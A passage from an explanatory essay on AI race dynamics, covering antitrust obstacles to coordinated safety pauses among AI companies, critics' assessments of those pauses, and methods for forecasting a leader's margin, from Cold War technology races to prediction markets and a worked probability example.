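To make a pause reliable, companies would want firm commitments, ways to check on each other and penalties for cheating. These measures would also make the pause look more like an illegal agreement, because they would all help a court establish that an agreement existed.

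Good intentions might not be a defence. A society of engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and the US Supreme Court rejected its argument that such competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harms are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company would still risk years of lawsuits and triple damages.

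The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance. They have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Felstead would prefer a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. The same would be true of the speed limits Amodei wants if Congress passed them. In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was close.

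Competition law doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, so a company that never slows down can't use it as an excuse. The law also seems to allow Irving's plan, in which one company pauses first and resumes if nobody follows, as long as the others decide independently. The plan would avoid a formal agreement, but each company could then restart whenever it liked.

### Are these steps enough?

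Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were "a good first step" but that companies were still deciding case by case when to slow down. He wants predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, and thinks the companies still haven't used the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, is more positive about OpenAI's pause. She argues that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than a fixed delay, so two weeks could be plenty for one problem and far too little for another. But the companies mostly decide for themselves when they have met the standard.

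Both companies also have strong financial reasons to look careful without falling behind. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors on the day of the Accord. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Caution can also be in a company's own interest. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thinks OpenAI is making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, staff can make a company slow down even when no law requires it. But he also expects commercial pressure to affect how long such efforts last.

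Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race. He says they spent years obstructing regulation instead of pushing to turn their voluntary promises into law. Anthropic's policy change in February supports part of his criticism, because the company dropped its earlier promise without ever having to pause while its rivals continued. Rivals have little reason to trust a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep.

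Anthropic replies that keeping the promise could have put less careful developers in front. Amodei adds that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, but says at other times it doesn't. Amodei's best answer to the critics is his call for legislation, because a law is harder for a company to rewrite than its own policy.

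## Forecasting who will be first, and by how much

A company that wants to use its lead for safety work has to predict when the next developer will catch up. Forecasters can look at earlier technology races, extrapolate from the gaps measured so far, write detailed scenarios, ask experts, or consult prediction markets. Most of these methods have mixed track records.

### Leads in earlier races

The simplest method is to look at how long past leads lasted. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom lists six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. For each one, he roughly estimates how many months after the first country the second country got it.

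| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | US, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), deployed | US, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
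| Missile with separately aimed warheads | US, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Three of the six lags were four months or less and the other three were three years or more, so the median of 20 months is not close to any of them. If the leader had waited six months longer than its rival before using each technology, the rival would have gone first in the three cases with the shorter lags. The median lead of 47 days between American AI companies would be the second shortest in the table.

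The lag also depends on what counts as having the technology. Bostrom's 36-month lag for the fusion bomb ends in 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got most of its power from fusion. If a bomb with some fusion counts, the lag would be about nine months, because the Soviet Union tested one in 1953. For ICBMs, who was first depends on the definition. The Soviet Union tested one successfully in August 1957, 15 months before the United States did, but the United States deployed first. So there is a precedent for a runner-up deploying first, although not because the leader was being careful.

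Leads were sometimes hidden in earlier races too. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas behind modern encryption by the early 1970s, and academics, apparently working independently, published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978.

Six cases is a small sample, and all of them were government projects. None of the technologies sped up its own development, as AI may be doing. The cases suggest that a lead of a few months to a few years would be normal, but they can't show which developer will have it. Bostrom's table also includes only races that both sides finished, which makes feared rivals seem more likely to finish than they are.

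### Races that one side imagined

Germany isn't in the table because it never built an atomic bomb. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one, feared that Germany would succeed first. In a University of Maryland dissertation, Houghton describes a belief that the German project was significantly ahead. According to the nuclear-history blog Restricted Data, American scientists' fears peaked in mid-1942.

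At about that time, Germany was giving up. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* explains that by the end of 1942 the Germans had decided a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued some research but never built an industrial programme.

The Americans learned this about two years later. Samuel Goudsmit led the scientific side of Alsos, a mission that followed Allied troops into Europe to look for evidence of German nuclear work. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his recollection of finding "irrefutable documentary evidence" in Strasbourg in November 1944 that Germany had no atomic weapons. The Manhattan Project continued anyway and carried out the first American test eight months later, two months after Germany surrendered.

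The "missile gap" was a mistaken estimate of how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. After the Soviet ICBM test and the first satellites in 1957, American intelligence agencies wrote that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. A CIA study (1975) dates the controversy from that judgement. A later *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, predicted 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. Air Force intelligence expected a number near the top of that range.

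In September 1961 the agencies cited new information and cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, 1961). Even that was probably too high. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the time, later wrote that the Soviets had exactly four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. If Ellsberg's figure is right, the estimate before the September cut was between 35 and 50 times too high. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) quotes his account and concludes that the American rush to build ICBMs was unnecessary as a deterrent.

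One of the papers in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) admits that nobody knew precisely how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had, or would have by 1963. Another argues that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it.

Forecasters can also expect a rival to take longer than it does. In September 1948 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one in August 1949. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to expect a longer wait. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave estimates in 1945 ranging from 5 to 20 years. He knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he doubted that the ruined Soviet economy could build the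 necessary industry.

Groves was right about the obstacles, but he hadn't allowed for Stalin's willingness to force the whole economy to overcome them. Gordin also blames vague questions. People said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1949. Some meant five years to a working reactor, while others meant a test or a stockpile.

In all three cases, the forecasters were wrong mainly about how hard the rival was trying. Germany and the Soviet missile programme made less effort than they could have, and Stalin put more effort into the bomb than Groves thought possible. These cases are famous because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often people misjudge a rival. An AI developer has better information in one respect, because it can test its rivals' public models, but it still has to guess what those rivals have in private and whether they intend to race.

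### Extending the measured gap

Forecasters can also draw a line through past measurements of the gap and extend it. Around June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) did this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, measuring how far the best open-weight model was behind the best closed one each month. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026.

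Dborin doubted his own headline. When he repeated the calculation on 18 sets of scores from the same testing company, the average gap stayed almost flat at just under five months. Open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind on coding to one or two, but had fallen slightly further behind on most of the other tests.

On 3 December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count, so the headline forecast was wrong by about three months. The flat average was closer, but it overestimated the lag by almost two months. Neither comparison is exact, because Raschka used the company's Progress Index rather than its Intelligence Index.

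Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows how quickly a narrowing lead can widen again. In August 2024, the best closed model led the best open-weight model by only 0.5% in Arena's vote-based ratings. By March 2026 the lead had grown to 3.3%, although a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have had open models soon moving ahead.

A forecast of the gap between two developers depends as much on the curve chosen as on the data. If the gap falls from eight months to four in a year, a straight line reaches zero a year later, after which the follower pulls ahead. If the gap instead halves every year, it will be two months at that point and will never reach zero. Both curves fit the two measurements. The halving curve seems more plausible for a follower that learns partly by copying, because the follower has less left to copy as the gap narrows.

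Extrapolation works best over a few months in which nothing important changes. A leader most needs it when considering a long pause, but it is least reliable then because the pause would change how fast the followers move.

### Scenarios and expert forecasts

A scenario can include changes that a trend line leaves out, such as a theft or a government takeover, but a detailed scenario is unlikely to come true as a whole. If it has ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%, so it makes more sense to score the details separately.

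*AI 2027* has DeepCent, its leading Chinese developer, about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. That was a good forecast. CAISI's tests that summer also put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 six months behind, although other estimates for Chinese models ranged from about one month to eight. The story has a two-month gap in September 2027, but it is too early to check that forecast.

*AI 2027* did worse on the lead between companies. It predicted a lead of three to nine months, but the AI Futures Project later estimated zero to two months. A reader of the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) objected that the group hadn't said which company was ahead, and thought that each company led at something different.

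The group also found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. That figure averages several categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but almost half of them were about computing power. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

A separate survey of forecasters made similar mistakes. Its respondents overestimated progress on the same test, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the best model reached 81%, but they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Experts are still useful for questions that have no trend line, such as how long a company's managers would really wait.

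A prediction in the annual *State of AI Report* shows how much a forecast's wording can matter. In October 2025, Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) summarised it as "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard." The full version predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. A longer explanation, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, added that the result should cover broad ability and last through routine updates, and that "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar."

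In July 2026 Kimi K3 came first on Arena's web development leaderboard. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counted this as a hit, while noting that the lead was on one task rather than overall. That is right by the prediction's short summary, but by its longer explanation the result should have counted as a miss, or at most a partial success.

Changing that one grade from a hit to a miss would lower the year's score from 45% to 35%, with half credit for partial successes. State of AI Report (2026) graded its own 2025 predictions as two hits, five partial successes and three misses. Its totals for all 69 predictions since 2018 are 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. According to the report, the misses were more often about timing than direction, which is a serious weakness when forecasting who will be first.

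A hit rate of 48% doesn't show whether the forecasters are good, because they didn't attach probabilities to their predictions. A forecaster who gives each event a 30% chance is doing well if about 30% of those events happen.

### What prediction markets ask

In a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if something happens and sells for 8 cents implies a roughly 8% chance that it will. These prices are from May to July 2026, before several important releases, so they don't show what traders expect now.

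| Question | What decides it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Will a Chinese company have the best model by 31 December 2026? | The highest score on Arena's overall text leaderboard at any check before the deadline | 8% (May) |
| Which companies will reach first place by 31 December? | The highest Arena rank | Google 77%, OpenAI 41%, xAI 21%, ByteDance 15%, DeepSeek 10% (May) |
| Will xAI have the best model at the end of December? | First place on Arena | 3% (29 July) |
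| Which company will have the best coding model at the end of 2026? | The top "Coding Average" on the test site LiveBench on 31 December | Anthropic 62%, OpenAI 31%, Google 6% (June) |

The details of a market's rules can decide who gets paid. In Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, a Chinese model has to score strictly higher than every other model. Polymarket uses Arena's scores without Arena's adjustment for answer style. In Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*, which had an earlier deadline, a tie for first place was enough. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* settles a persistent tie by alphabetical order, so Google would beat xAI. Kimi K3's first place in web development, which the *State of AI Report* counted as a Chinese lead, doesn't count in any of the three markets.

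The prices are sometimes inconsistent. In May, Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* gave ByteDance a 15% chance of reaching first place. ByteDance is Chinese, so the chance that some Chinese company would reach first place should have been at least 15%, but traders in the other market put it at 8%. The difference between rank and score may explain part of this gap, and thin trading probably explains much of the rest. The market with the 8% price had only 195 traders and about $25,000 in trades by June, and Alibaba's 9% price in the company market wasn't based on any trades.

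Traders may also know less than the companies do. Solflare's market *Which AI company will have the best coding model at the end of 2026* bans anyone with important non-public information from trading. This rule is fair to other traders, but it excludes the people who know most about unreleased models.

A bigger problem is that a developer's chance of being first doesn't show the size of the lead. A developer that is always two weeks behind and one that is always five years behind both have almost no chance of being first. The 3% for xAI in Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* (2026) could fit either case. These markets also don't cover who will first use a dangerous capability inside a company.

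A more useful market would have traders forecast how many days will pass between the first and second companies reaching a stated score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because that gap matters to a leader deciding how long to wait. Another market could cover the same gap on the condition that the leader had announced a pause of at least two months.

### A worked forecast

A forecaster can combine estimates of the lead and the delay into a probability that the runner-up deploys first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the lead is 2, 5 or 9 months, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Suppose also that the leader waits 1, 4 or 12 months longer than the runner-up for safety, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Assume for now that the lead and this extra delay are independent.

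Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of each combination. The runner-up is first in the bold combinations, where the extra delay is longer than the lead.

| Extra delay | Lead of 2 months | Lead of 5 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 4 months | **9%** | 12% | 9% |
| 12 months | **6%** | **8%** | **6%** |

The bold figures add up to 29%. Comparing averages would have hidden this risk. The average lead is 5.3 months and the average extra delay is 4.1 months, which would make the leader seem to have more than a month to spare.

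Changing the assumptions can move the answer a long way, or not at all.

| Change to the example | Chance that the runner-up is first |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| The 12-month delay becomes 24 months | 29% |
| The 4-month delay becomes 6 months | 41% |
| The 1-month and 12-month delays swap probabilities | 59% |
| The leads become 1, 2 and 3 months | 50% |
| The leader never waits 4 months when it is only 2 months ahead | 20% |
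| The leader waits 4 months exactly when it is 2 months ahead | 50% |

Doubling the longest delay has no effect because 12 months already exceeds every possible lead. Adding two months to the middle delay has a much larger effect because the delay then exceeds the five-month lead as well. Leads of one to three months are more like those between American companies, while the original leads are more like those between the United States and China.

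In the last two rows, each lead and each delay has the same overall probability as in the original example, and only the correlation between them differs. A leader that waits longer when it is well ahead runs less risk than one that waits just as long on average but takes its longer waits when its lead is small.

A careless runner-up waits less, which makes the leader's extra delay longer. So if the runner-up is careless half the time, halving the 29% to about 15% underestimates how often a careless runner-up is first. Halving would be correct only if carelessness were unrelated to the extra delay.

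Suppose the extra delay is 1, 4 or 12 months with probabilities of 30%, 35% and 35% against a careless runner-up, and 70%, 25% and 5% against a careful one. These average to the original probabilities, so the runner-up is still first 29% of the time. But that 29% is now made up of about 23% where the runner-up is careless and about 6% where it is careful, so a rival that overtakes a patient leader is more likely than the average rival to be careless.

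The leader could avoid being overtaken by never letting its extra delay exceed its lead. In the original example, that would reduce the runner-up's chance of being first from 29% to zero. It would also reduce the average extra delay from 4.1 months to about 2.6, so the leader would lose more than a third of its extra time for safety. The leader would also have to know its lead and how long the runner-up would wait. If it thought it was five months ahead when it was only two, it could still wait three months too long.
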